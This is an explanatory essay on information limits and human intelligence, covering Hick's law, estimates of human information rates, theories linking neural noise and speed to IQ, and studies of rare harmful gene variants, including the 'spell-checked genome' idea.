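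Leighton and colleagues also found that the controller that uses the least information makes deliberate mistakes. For a target of 70%, it should sometimes flip a switch that is already off. A controller that never did so would need more information to reach the same target. When information is scarce, some errors may be a sign of efficient design rather than a fault.

They applied the bound to bacteria that swim towards food, for which biologists have estimated information rates of about a hundredth of a bit per second. *E. coli* swims straight and then tumbles into a new direction, a strategy markedly worse than the best possible one. Some other species reverse instead of tumbling. For a bacterium with very little information and limited senses, reversing comes as close to the bound as any strategy can, so these species may have evolved the best available method.

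The theorem covers only steady states of systems whose undisturbed behaviour depends only on their present state. Leighton and colleagues leave open how much information it takes to move a system from one state to another in a fixed time.

### How much information does a goal need?

All these theorems limit what a system can do with a given amount of information. They don't determine how many bits a real goal requires, and entropy is an imperfect guide to that number. If the goal is to turn a switch off, a controller that always turns it on removes as much entropy as one that always turns it off, but fails completely. Touchette and Lloyd therefore describe limiting entropy as only a prerequisite for control.

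There is also no standard way to convert bits of information into results. Cao and Feito describe tiny devices that push particles in one direction by switching a force on and off. The extra speed that feedback can add is at most proportional to the square root of the information per observation, and the extra power is at most proportional to the information. With a quarter of the information, the limit on extra speed would fall by half and the limit on extra power by three-quarters. They also noted that nobody had yet developed a general theory linking information to performance.

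Prior knowledge can replace some new information. If the player knows that the prize is in the red box half the time, she starts with 2.40 bits of uncertainty instead of 3, and the minimum falls from six answers to five. Ashby gives the example of a board with 144 squares, 40 of them black. If the black squares are scattered at random, finding one takes about 3.6 tries on average, but someone who knows that they form chequered patches in certain parts of the board needs at most about 2.4. He thought that after two centuries of science, people rarely faced problems they knew nothing about. The theorems do not show how far existing knowledge will apply to a new problem.

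The supply of information can also vary. A player needs at least six answers from an informant who is right 90% of the time, but would need at least four from one who is right 99% of the time. A player who could open the boxes herself would not need an informant.

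## Do slow or noisy brains make people less intelligent?

Some people react faster or more consistently than others, and psychologists have tried to explain intelligence by both differences. Some propose that intelligent people process more bits per second, and others that their brains make fewer errors when passing signals between nerve cells. These explanations are hard to separate because people who are prone to errors can often avoid them by slowing down.

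### Hick's law

In 1952, the British psychologist William Hick asked people to watch between two and ten lamps and press the matching key when one lit up. They took longer when there were more lamps, but each doubling of the number added about the same amount of time. Doubling the number of equally likely lamps adds 1 bit, so reaction time rises in a straight line with the number of bits in the choice. This is Hick's law:

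reaction time = *a* + *b* × bits

Here *a* is the time it takes to see a lamp and move a finger, and *b* is the extra time for each bit. If *a* is 200 milliseconds and *b* is 150, someone takes 350 milliseconds to respond with two lamps, 500 with four and 650 with eight. Hick's own formula adds one to the number of lamps, to allow for uncertainty about when a lamp will light.

A year later, the American psychologist Ray Hyman made some lamps light more often than others, which lowered the entropy without changing the number of lamps. Average reaction times fell too, so they depended on the bits and not just on the number of lamps. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes a similar result for movement. Paul Fitts used bits to measure how hard a target is to reach, and found that people moved at a roughly constant number of bits per second across a range of conditions.

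However, the time per bit depends on practice and on the task, so it isn't a fixed property of a brain. In a 1959 experiment, one volunteer reacted as quickly to four lights as to two after tens of thousands of practice trials. In another experiment that year, the keys themselves vibrated under people's fingers, and the number of keys had little effect on reaction time. People doing Hick's task may therefore spend much of the time remembering which key belongs to which lamp.

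### Bits per second and IQ

Arthur Jensen, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that *b* might explain differences in intelligence. If one person needs 20 milliseconds per bit and another needs 40, the first processes information twice as fast, and her advantage grows as problems get more complex.

Jensen built a box with a home button and eight lamps in a semicircle, each with its own button. When a lamp lit up, the person lifted a finger from the home button and pressed the one beside the lamp. Jensen timed the two movements separately, hoping to separate thinking from moving. But people could lift the finger first and work out which button to press while moving, which would make them seem to think faster than they did.

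In Jensen's 1987 review of the results, the time per bit (*b*) had a correlation of only about −0.1 with intelligence, while average reaction time had a correlation of about −0.2. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation that two measures have in common.) His theory predicted that *b* would have the stronger correlation, although *b* is also harder to measure reliably because it depends on small differences between reaction times.

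In Germany, Siegfried Lehrl and Bernd Fischer went further and tried to build intelligence out of bits. They timed people reading a row of 20 random letters aloud and counted about 5 bits for each letter, so someone who finished in 6.7 seconds had processed 15 bits per second. They also estimated how long information stays available in short-term memory, and multiplied the two:

capacity = 15 bits per second × 5.4 seconds ≈ 80 bits

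These are their figures for an average adult. A scale like this would have a true zero, unlike the IQ scale, so one could say that one person has twice the capacity of another.

However, the number of bits depends on which other characters the reader might have seen. People read digits aloud about as fast as letters, but a random digit contains only 3.3 bits. Testing people with digits would therefore cut their measured rate by about a third, even though they were no slower. In 1996, Richard Roberts and two colleagues compared the measure with a wide range of mental tests and rejected the claim that it underlies intelligence.

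Speed has some connection with intelligence. In 2008, Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon reviewed 172 studies and found an average correlation of −0.24 between intelligence and various measures of the time people take. With that correlation, someone one standard deviation faster than average would have an expected IQ of about 104.

| Measure | Size of the correlation with intelligence | Variation in common |
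|---|---|---|
| Time per bit in Hick's task | about 0.1 | 1% |
| Mental speed, average of 172 studies | 0.24 | 6% |
| Inspection time | about 0.3 | 9% |
| Odd-man-out reaction time | 0.3 to 0.6 | 9% to 36% |

Inspection time is the shortest glimpse someone needs to tell which of two lines is longer. They can take as long as they like to answer, so the result can't simply reflect how fast they move. In the odd-man-out task, three lamps light up and the person presses the button for the lamp furthest from the other two, which takes a little reasoning.

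Many of these studies tested students, whose intelligence varies less than the general public's, and this lowers the correlations. Ian Deary and colleagues avoided the problem in 2001 by testing 900 Scots in their fifties from a population sample. Intelligence correlated −0.31 with reaction time to a single signal and −0.49 with reaction time when any of four signals could appear. The second correlation is substantial, but it leaves about three-quarters of the variation in test scores unexplained.

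### Ten bits per second

Even if people differ in how many bits they process per second, they all seem to process very few. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements of human performance from nearly a century of research and concluded that people act at about 10 bits per second. By comparison, a typical American home internet connection can download about 262 million bits per second, according to The New York Times (2024).

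Zheng and Meister count only the differences between actions that matter for the task. How hard a typist hits the keys doesn't count, for example, because it doesn't change the text. An advanced typist copying a manuscript types about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character contains only about 1 bit of information, so she works at about 10 bits per second.

Her fingers may be slowing her down. To check this, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before covering his eyes. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or about 65 bits, so he took in nearly 12 bits per second before he had to solve anything by hand. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 226 bits, or 18 per second.

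| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing the right key, as in Hick's task | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

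The figures vary tenfold, so "about 10" is only an order of magnitude. Other measurements fall in or near the same range. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated 3 to 4 bits per second for the mental control that decides what gets priority. People pointing with a computer mouse managed 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*.

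Some of the higher figures depend heavily on assumptions. In the object-recognition experiment, people saw 16 drawings for half a second, and most could name two. The researcher assumed they were choosing from 1,000 familiar nouns, which makes each name worth about 10 bits and gives 40 bits per second. If he had assumed 32,000 nouns, the same performance would have given 60 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister focus mainly on the contrast with the senses. They estimate that the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit up to 1.6 billion bits per second, roughly a hundred million times what a person uses. *Vision* (2025) gives a much smaller ratio of about 200,000 to one, with people recognising about 40 bits per second out of the roughly one megabyte that the eye sends to the brain. The estimates differ partly because Zheng and Meister start from the most that the light-sensitive cells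 could transmit, before the retina compresses the signal. On either estimate, people use a tiny part of what reaches their eyes.

Nobody has a convincing explanation for this gap. A single cell in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person does. Zheng and Meister think the gap exists largely because the senses work on millions of signals in parallel while people think about one thing at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be less puzzling if we could have 1,000 thoughts at once.

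The main criticism is that the estimate leaves out what people do without thinking. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has an interest in the answer, calculates that posture alone takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints that each take one of ten positions, ten times a second. This figure is too high because it treats the positions as independent, when a knee's position depends on the hip's and on where the knee was a tenth of a second earlier. Still, someone crossing a rocky stream while talking probably uses more than 10 bits per second.

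*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove per second. It doesn't count everything the brain does.

The rate at which a person produces bits is a poor measure of intelligence. A chess player who chooses among about 30 legal moves produces roughly 5 bits per move. If she makes 40 moves in two hours of thinking, she produces about 200 bits, or 0.03 per second. A copy typist is more than 300 times faster, but hardly anyone would call copying the more intelligent activity. A weak chess player who moves at the same pace as a grandmaster also produces as many bits, even though the grandmaster chooses better moves.

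The limit does not apply to machines either. Zheng and Meister note that organisers let programs compete with people at the video game StarCraft only if the programs are slowed to a human rate of action.

### The Hendricksons' theory of errors

Alan and Elaine Hendrickson, who worked with Hans Eysenck in London, proposed in 1980 that intelligence depends on how reliably the brain transmits signals. In their theory, solving a problem requires a long chain of transmissions between nerve cells. If each one succeeds with probability *R*, and failures are independent, the chance that *n* of them all succeed is

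*R* × *R* × … × *R* = *R*ⁿ

A small difference in *R* makes a large difference to long chains:

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A brain that makes a tenth as many errors can therefore complete chains of steps about ten times as long with the same success. Two people who get each step right 99% and 99.9% of the time would do almost equally well on easy problems, but only the second would have a realistic chance of solving a problem of 1,000 steps. The theory could also explain g, because the same reliability would affect every kind of mental test.

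The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that one error ruins the whole chain and that nothing repairs it. That assumption matters just as much for AI systems that work through many steps. In the brain, it can't be literally true of single synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, because many of them lose more than half of the impulses that reach them. At a reliability of 50%, a chain of only ten synapses would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. The brain must therefore combine many signals, and *R* must describe the reliability of some larger step.

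The Hendricksons also proposed a way to measure the errors. Electroencephalography (EEG) can record the brain's electrical response to a sound through electrodes on the scalp. The response to one tone is hard to see among the brain's other activity, so researchers play dozens of tones and average the recordings. Activity unrelated to the tone mostly cancels out, leaving a wavy line called an averaged evoked potential.

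The Hendricksons reasoned that errors would make each response slightly different. A peak that came at the same moment every time would survive the averaging, but if its timing varied, peaks would coincide with troughs and flatten the average. An accurate brain should therefore produce an average with more and sharper peaks. They measured this by the length of the line, as if laying a piece of string along it and pulling it straight. They also measured how much the separate responses varied. They expected intelligent people to have longer strings and less variance.

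Earlier work had looked at how quickly the brain's response appeared, with modest results. Blinkhorn and Hendrickson (1982), in *Averaged evoked responses and psychometric intelligence*, report correlations of up to 0.35, and the direction seemed to depend on which sense the experimenters stimulated. The Hendricksons claimed correlations with IQ of 0.7 to 0.8. The largest study, which Elaine Hendrickson published in 1982, covered 219 schoolchildren. A correlation of 0.8 would mean that brain responses recorded during a few minutes of listening to tones account for nearly two-thirds of the variation in IQ, far more than any test of reaction time does.

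Blinkhorn and Hendrickson's study, published in *Nature*, supported the claim, but its participants were highly selected, which makes the result hard to interpret. If everyone in a group has a similar IQ, the correlation will be lower than in the general population. Researchers can correct for this. A correlation of 0.5 in a group whose IQs vary half as much as the public's would become about 0.76. But the correction magnifies any chance error in a small sample. The study was also not fully independent, since Elaine Hendrickson co-wrote it.

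### What later tests found

Other laboratories did not get such high correlations. Even Eysenck, who had promoted the theory, could not reproduce the Hendricksons' results when he and Paul Barrett closely followed their procedure in 1992.

One explanation was attention. The Hendricksons' subjects had only to sit and listen. In 1993, Timothy Bates and Eysenck had people concentrate on a task during the recording, and the correlation reversed, so that more intelligent people had shorter strings. Bates and Eysenck suggested that more intelligent people use less brain activity when they have a task to do.

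In a further experiment, 21 people heard tones twice, once without having to attend and once while counting the unusual ones. Strings got shorter with attention in people with high IQs and longer in people with low IQs. This change accounted for 53% of the variation in test scores, a correlation of 0.73. But with only 21 people, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, and picking the best of several electrodes would have raised the reported figure.

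Burns, Nettelbeck and Cooper (1996), in *The string measure of the event-related potential, IQ and inspection time*, recorded people's event-related potentials while they compared briefly shown lines, a task that demands concentration. String length was related to inspection time and to one speeded subtest, as the Hendricksons predicted. But its correlation with the full IQ score was close to zero, whereas the Hendricksons' theory predicted a positive correlation and the attention theory a negative one.

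Differences in procedure might explain the low correlations, but *A test of the hendrickson postulate* (Robinson, 1997) tested the step that links errors to string length. Robinson recorded 76 people in six age groups and took care to reproduce the original conditions. If errors flatten the average, people whose separate responses vary more should have shorter strings. Robinson found a strong relationship in the opposite direction. String length came from fast brain waves, and people whose fast activity varied more from one tone to the next had longer strings.

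One possible reason is that averaging never removes all the background activity. An average of 90 recordings still contains about a tenth of it, which adds wiggles that lengthen the line. A noisier brain could therefore have a longer string regardless of what happens at its synapses.

Robinson concluded that his results disproved the theory. They show that string length does not measure transmission errors, but they leave open whether reliability affects intelligence, because the Hendricksons never measured *R* itself.

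### Why the slowest responses matter

Variable reaction times are another possible sign of a noisy brain. Even in the simplest task, a person may take 300 milliseconds on one trial and 500 on the next. Jensen found that people with higher intelligence scores vary less, and he came to regard this as a better clue to intelligence than average speed. In a 2016 meta-analysis by Philipp Doebler and Barbara Scheffler, however, variability correlated with intelligence only about as strongly as average speed did. The two measures also overlap, because slower people nearly always vary more.

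In 1990, Gerald Larson and David Alderton tested 303 US Navy recruits and sorted each recruit's reaction times from fastest to slowest. Intelligence had a correlation of −0.20 with the recruits' fastest responses and −0.37 with their slowest. This pattern became known as the worst-performance rule. Anna-Lena Schubert's 2019 meta-analysis of 23 datasets confirmed that slow responses are more closely related to intelligence than fast ones are.

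Less intelligent people may give more very slow responses because they lose concentration more often. Christoph Löffler, Schubert and colleagues tested this explanation in 2022 by measuring lapses through people's own reports, behaviour and brain waves, and found that lapses explained only part of the rule.

The diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, can explain the rule without lapses. It describes a choice between two answers as a gradual build-up of evidence. The total starts halfway between two boundaries, one for each answer, and moves towards the correct answer's boundary at an average speed called the drift rate. Noise pushes it back and forth. The person answers when the total reaches either boundary, so a cautious person sets the boundaries further apart. The model adds a fixed time for seeing the signal and moving the hand.

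The table gives the model's predictions for four imaginary people, leaving out that fixed time.

| Person | Drift rate | Noise | Distance between boundaries | Correct answers | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.8 seconds |
| Ben | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 73% | 0.9 seconds |
| Clara | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 88% | 3.0 seconds |
| David | 1 | 2 | 8 | 88% | 3.0 seconds |

Ben gathers evidence half as fast as Anna and makes more than twice as many errors. Clara has the same drift rate as Ben but is more careful, so she is as accurate as Anna but takes four times as long. A low drift rate also delays slow responses much more than fast ones, which produces the worst-performance rule.

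In 2010, Ratcliff, Anjali Thapar and Gail McKoon applied the model to adults of different ages. People with higher IQs had higher drift rates, but were not noticeably more or less cautious and did not have a shorter fixed time. Older people were slower mainly because they were more cautious and had a longer fixed time. The link between IQ and speed therefore seems to come from the quality of the evidence people extract, not from faster senses or hand movements.

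This doesn't settle whether noise is to blame. Suppose David's signal, noise and boundaries are all twice as large as Clara's. The model predicts the same accuracy and the same spread of reaction times for both, because behaviour depends only on the relative sizes of these three quantities. Researchers therefore fix the noise at a standard value, so a high drift rate may mean less noise, a stronger signal, or both.

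### Neural noise and cause

Noise in the brain is difficult to measure directly, so researchers now often estimate it from the background activity in an EEG recording. In this activity, faster waves are weaker, and the rate at which strength falls is called the slope. Many researchers interpret a flat slope, with relatively more fast activity, as a sign of noise. In 2024, Matthew Euler and colleagues compared this slope with the test scores of 166 students. Students with steeper slopes tended to react faster. In recordings made with eyes open, they also tended to have higher general ability, but this result came from a secondary analysis, and the slope was not related to processing speed or working memory in particular. The slope also changes with age and alertness, so it is at best an indirect measure of noise.

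Zheng and Meister doubt that noise seriously limits thought. A single fibre in the optic nerve can signal the arrival of a visual feature to within a millisecond, and one cell in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as precisely as the whole monkey can. They accept that random events in cells may limit how much information gets through. But some of what looks like noise may be a signal about something the experimenter can't see, such as an itch on the monkey's head. They are explaining why all people are slow, so small differences in noise could still help explain why some people are more intelligent than others.

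Even a perfect measure of noise would not show whether noise causes differences in intelligence. Schubert and colleagues reported in 2017 that the timing of later brain responses accounted for about 80% of the variation in general ability among 122 adults, after they had statistically removed measurement error. That is far more than reaction times account for, and it comes from one modest sample. If differences in speed caused anywhere near that much of the variation, making people faster should raise their test scores.

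Experiments have not found that slow brains make people less intelligent. In 2018, Schubert and colleagues gave people nicotine or a placebo. Nicotine made their reactions and brain responses faster but did not improve their scores on an intelligence test. The American ACTIVE trial, which began in the late 1990s, gave some of its 2,832 older participants training in mental speed. They became faster at the kind of task they had practised, but did no better on tests of reasoning or memory. Both experiments changed adults' speed by a limited amount, so lifelong differences in speed could still affect how much a child learns.

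Adding noise to the brain doesn't always do harm, either. In 2018, Onno van der Groen and colleagues applied weak, random electrical currents to the visual cortex of people judging the direction of faintly moving dots. The right amount of noise increased the drift rate, the speed at which people gather evidence for a decision. A little noise can lift a weak signal over the threshold at which a cell responds, although too much will obscure it. This effect concerns faint images, and we shouldn't expect the same for reasoning.

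Speed, consistency and intelligence may instead share a cause. Harmful gene variants, poor health or differences in how brain regions connect could affect all three. Garlick (2002), in *Understanding the Nature of the General Factor of Intelligence*, proposes that the cause is neural plasticity, the brain's ability to adapt its connections to experience. Someone with more plasticity would become better at every skill she practised, which would produce g even if each skill used different connections. Well-adapted connections might also carry signals faster and more reliably, in which case her quick and consistent reactions would result from how well her brain learns.

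## Do genetic flaws hold human intelligence down?

Harmful gene variants could explain why quick, consistent reactions tend to go with high intelligence, since a brain built with fewer faults might do better at everything. They could also be lowering everyone's intelligence. If so, people without them might be more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

A variant is a difference in DNA between people, often a change to a single letter. Most variants have no noticeable effect, but some damage a gene, so the body makes too little of a protein or a faulty version of it.

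### Why everyone carries harmful variants

Every child has several dozen new mutations, which are changes in DNA that neither parent inherited. Natural selection tends to remove the harmful ones, because people who carry them have slightly fewer surviving children on average. But selection works slowly when the harm is small, so harmful variants accumulate until selection removes them as fast as new ones appear, a state called mutation-selection balance.

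Mild genetic flaws can build up in a population because they take longer to disappear than severe ones, which stay rare. Suppose mutation breaks a particular gene in one child in 50,000, and carriers have 2% fewer children than other people. Each broken copy will last about 50 generations on average, so about one person in 1,000 will carry one. If the same were true of all 20,000 or so human genes, the average person would carry 20 broken copies. If carriers instead had 20% fewer children, each copy would last only about five generations and the average person would carry two.

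The theory would explain why genetic differences in intelligence persist. *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants* (Marioni, Penke and colleagues, 2014) notes that general cognitive ability is highly heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for much of the variation between people. More intelligent people also tend to be healthier and live longer. According to Slate Star Codex's *Myers’ Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (2016), someone with an IQ of 115 is 20% more likely to reach the age of 76 than someone with an IQ of 100. Natural selection should have removed the genetic differences in such a useful trait long ago, unless new mutations keep replacing them. The brain depends on so many genes that mutations in much of the genome could affect it.

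Smithsonian magazine's *Is There a Gene That Makes People Stupid?* describes Kevin Mitchell's suggestion to look for mutations that lower intelligence. He reasoned that mutations that raised it during human evolution would have spread until everyone had them.

### The first tests

If Mitchell is right, people with more harmful variants should have lower scores. Yeo, Gangestad and colleagues looked for this among alcohol-dependent adults in New Mexico in *Rare Copy Number Deletions Predict Individual Variation in Intelligence* (2011). They counted rare deletions, which are missing stretches of DNA at least 1,000 letters long. They had DNA from 202 people, but only 77 had taken an IQ test, and they excluded three of these as outliers. Among the remaining 74, the total length of a person's deletions correlated with IQ at −0.30.

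In such a small group, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from −0.08 to −0.49. The number of deletions, as opposed to their length, had no clear relationship with IQ. The correlation was −0.68 among the 31 white participants and only −0.11 among the 42 others. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large contrast. The researchers thought differences in family background, such as parents' income, might explain the contrast, but they had no data on family background. Three later studies with much larger samples did not find the effect.

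Marioni and colleagues studied a different kind of variant in nearly 1,500 Scots born in 1921 or 1936. All had taken an intelligence test at school at age 11, and they took it again at about 79 (those born in 1921) or 70 (those born in 1936). The researchers looked at the exome, the small part of the genome that codes for proteins, and counted each person's rare single-letter changes that alter a protein. A change counted as rare if it appeared in at most 1% of the copies of the gene in the population. The average person had about 185 of these changes, with a standard deviation of 17.

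The count had no significant relationship with intelligence at either age. Given the margin of error, it could explain at most about 0.4% of the variation in childhood scores in the larger group. But a raw count gives a harmless change in an unimportant gene the same weight as a change that destroys an essential one. The DNA test also missed many of the rarest variants, which are the most likely to be harmful. The participants were healthier than average and had scored well above the national average at school, so people with many harmful variants may have been missing from the sample.

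### Half a million exomes

Later studies sequenced the whole exome and focused on variants that are probably harmful. The largest sample comes from UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 British volunteers. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*, analysed 454,787 of its participants and checked the results in three other groups, for a total of 485,930 people. They looked at years of education, reaction time and a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning.

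People with more protein-truncating variants, which cut a protein short and usually disable that copy of the gene, had less education, slower reactions and lower reasoning scores. Chen and colleagues also identified eight individual genes in which such variants were associated with lower results. One of them, *KDM5B*, helps control which other genes are active as nerve cells develop. About one participant in 1,900 had a truncated copy. On average, these people had about a year and a half less schooling than others and scored 0.55 standard deviations lower on reasoning, or about 8 IQ points. Their reactions were also 0.45 standard deviations slower, so a single damaged gene can affect both speed and reasoning.

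A link between a variant and low scores doesn't prove that the variant causes them. For *KDM5B*, however, the researchers also tested mice. Those with one disabled copy had worse spatial memory than normal mice, and those with two did worse still. This makes it likely that the gene matters in people too.

In October 2026, *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*, by Van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, extended the list to 26 genes. Many UK Biobank participants had never taken the reasoning test, so the researchers estimated the missing scores from 82 other facts about each person. These estimates are rough, with a correlation of only 0.46 with real scores where both were available. But damaging variants in the newly found genes were also associated with lower scores in two groups of British children who had taken real tests.

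For each of the 26 genes, people with damaging variants had lower scores on average, typically by between 0.25 and 1 standard deviation. The results hardly changed when the researchers left out people diagnosed with developmental conditions. In *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, Fenner, Holmans and colleagues (2026) also found that damaging variants were associated with lower general ability among 76,783 people without schizophrenia. So the variants also affect people who don't have these conditions.

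But each of these variants is extremely rare. The carriers that van den Berg and colleagues list add up to about one person in 200 with a damaging variant in any of the 26 genes, so repairing all of these genes would not help the other 199.

### Does the effect last?

Malawsky, Koko and colleagues followed the effect through childhood in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (July 2026). They reported on 6,495 children from the Bristol area with IQ scores for ages 4, 8 and 16. Only about 1,000 children had taken the test at age 4, so the researchers estimated many of the early scores from other tests and information.

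They scored each child's rare variant burden, giving more weight to variants that selection removes faster. If a variant in one gene reduces its carriers' expected number of children by 5% and a variant in another reduces it by 20%, a child with both has a burden of 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. This is a better measure than Marioni's raw count, because genes under stronger selection also tend to matter more for reasoning.

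Children with a higher burden of damaging variants had lower IQs, and these variants together explained 1.4% of the variation in IQ at age 4. As a check, the researchers also scored rare variants that don't alter a protein and found no relationship with IQ. In a comparison of 958 children with their parents, the children's own variants predicted their IQs about as well after allowing for their parents' variants, which suggests that family background doesn't fully explain the link.

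The link weakened with age. At age 4, truncating variants were related to IQ nearly four times as strongly near the bottom of the range as near the top, but by 16 there was no clear difference. Malawsky and colleagues suggest that some children recover from early health problems, such as heart defects or poor hearing, that had slowed their learning. Other genes may compensate for the damaged one as the brain develops. For adults, they cite a 2023 estimate that rare coding variants explain about 1% of the variation in cognitive performance.

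### Common variants explain more

Common variants have much smaller individual effects. In the largest study of education, the typical variant found is associated with a difference of 1.4 weeks of schooling, compared with a year and a half for a truncated *KDM5B*. But there are thousands of common variants and everybody carries many, so together they explain far more of the variation.

| Genetic differences counted | Share of variation in cognitive scores |
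|---|---|
| All, estimated from twins and siblings | 60–80% |
| Common variants | 16–23% |
| Variants that common ones don't track well (Hill and colleagues) | about 31% |
| Rare damaging coding variants, age 4 | 1.4% |
| Rare coding variants, adults | about 1% |

The third row comes from *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence* (Hill, Arslan and colleagues, 2018), which studied about 20,000 Scots, many of them related to each other. Close relatives share long stretches of DNA, including rare variants that a standard test misses. If relatives are more alike in intelligence than their common variants predict, the missed variants may be responsible. The researchers allowed for similarities between partners, between siblings and within households, and concluded that the missed variants explain more of the differences in intelligence than the common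 ones do.

Hill and colleagues consider this consistent with mutation-selection balance. It allows for a large contribution from harmful variants outside the protein-coding genes, where the other studies didn't look. But similarity between relatives is indirect evidence, and the method doesn't show which variants are responsible or whether they lower or raise intelligence.

None of these studies supports claims about why average scores differ between populations. They compare people within a population, and nearly all the large samples consist of people with European ancestry. Chen and colleagues also had data on 9,224 people of South Asian ancestry and 8,406 of African ancestry, too few to test their findings. Yeo and colleagues found no significant difference in deletions between their white participants and the others, and concluded that deletions did not contribute to the difference in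 the two groups' scores. Group averages can differ because of environment even when genes explain most of the variation within each group, just as wheat from one bag can grow taller in a field with better soil.

### The spell-checked genome

In 2012, Gregory Cochran, a physicist who turned to genetics, proposed on his blog that a "spell-checked" genome might produce extraordinary people. A geneticist would compare a person's DNA with other people's and replace each rare variant with the usual version. Genetic Literacy Project's *Spell-checking the genome to remove burden of bad genetic mutations* (2014) quotes his view that everyone has "many hidden genetic flaws that reduce performance and efficiency in many ways". If every harmful variant does a little damage, removing them all might raise intelligence beyond anything yet seen. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom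 also suggested that people with such genomes might have exceptional minds and bodies.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of the gain. Suppose each person carries *N* harmful variants on average, and each lowers intelligence by the same amount, *d* standard deviations. If people inherit the variants independently, the number they carry will have a standard deviation of about √*N*. With an average of 100, for example, about two-thirds of people will carry between 90 and 110. The share of the variation in intelligence that the variants explain, *V*, is then

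*V* = *N* × *d*²

so each variant costs √(*V*/*N*) standard deviations. Removing all *N* raises the average by

gain = *N* × *d* = √(*N* × *V*) standard deviations.

If *V* is 1%, the gain is 7.5 IQ points for *N* = 25 and 15 points for *N* = 100. In the second case, each variant lowers IQ by 0.15 points. Someone with ten fewer variants than average is 1.5 points ahead, which is hard to notice, but the average person loses 15 points. Variants that explain very little of the difference between people could therefore still lower average IQ a great deal.

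The table gives the gain in IQ points for several values of *N* and *V*.

| Harmful variants per person (*N*) | *V* = 1% | *V* = 10% | *V* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| 25 | 7.5 | 24 | 41 |
| 100 | 15 | 47 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 47 | 150 | 260 |

If IQs follow a bell curve, the most intelligent of 8 billion people should be about 95 points above average. Bringing an average person up to that level would require an *N* of about 4,000 if *V* is 1%, or about 130 if *V* is 30%. If *N* is 100 and *V* is 1%, a person with an IQ of 160 would be expected to carry 96 harmful variants, hardly fewer than anyone else. Removing them would still add about 14 points, producing an exceptional but not unprecedented mind.

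### Which values are realistic?

For the most damaging variants, *N* seems to be small. In Malawsky's study, about one child in ten had a truncating burden below 0.01, and so had practically none of the truncating variants that selection removes quickly. For these variants, those children are already close to the spell-checked person. If such variants are scattered at random, a tenth of children having none implies an average of about 2.3 per child. Even if these variants explained the whole 1%, removing them would raise the average by only about 2 points.

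Marioni's raw count provides another check. In the larger Scottish group, at the upper end of the margin of error, each rare variant lowers the childhood test score by about 0.046 points. Removing all 185 would then add about 8.5 points, or about 8 IQ points, since the standard deviation among Scottish children of that age was 16 points. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because the sample lacked people with low scores.

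The figure of 1% for *V* may also seem too low. The method behind it assumes that rare variants of the same kind have the same effect, as *Rare coding variant architecture and gene discovery from 130,000 sequenced cases* explains. *A method to estimate the contribution of rare coding variants* compares this approach, which adds up the variants in each gene, with one that lets each variant have its own effect. Across 31 traits, the first approach gave estimates that were 79% lower on average. If the same is true of intelligence, rare coding variants might explain about 5% of the variation.

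However, the lower figure is probably the right one here. The gain from removing every variant depends on the average effect, which the adding-up method measures. Variants that raise intelligence also increase variation, but removing them would lower average intelligence.

Hill's 31% should be treated with even more caution for the same reason. If 60% of the hidden variants lower intelligence, 40% raise it, and all the effects are equally large, replacing every one of them would bring only a fifth of the gain in the table. With *N* = 100 and *V* = 30%, the gain would fall from 82 points to 16. A spell-checker that could identify the harmful variants could do better, but Cochran's method selects variants only by how rare they are.

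Unequal effects also reduce the gain. Suppose the average person carries 90 mild variants and 10 that are each ten times as harmful. If together they explain 1% of the variation, removing all 100 gains 8.6 points instead of 15. The few severe variants account for most of that 1%, so the mild ones can do less damage. Real effects vary widely, so the figures in the table are upper limits for each *N* and *V*.

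### What else could go wrong?

The model assumes that the harm from each variant simply adds up. Chen and colleagues found some support for this. Rare damaging variants lowered education and reasoning by about the same amount whether or not people's common variants were favourable. But most of these people had only one or two severe variants, so the finding may not hold for removing a hundred mild ones at once. If two genes can do the same job, for example, a person may be badly affected only when both are broken. Repairing either gene would then bring most of the benefit, and repairing the other would add little.

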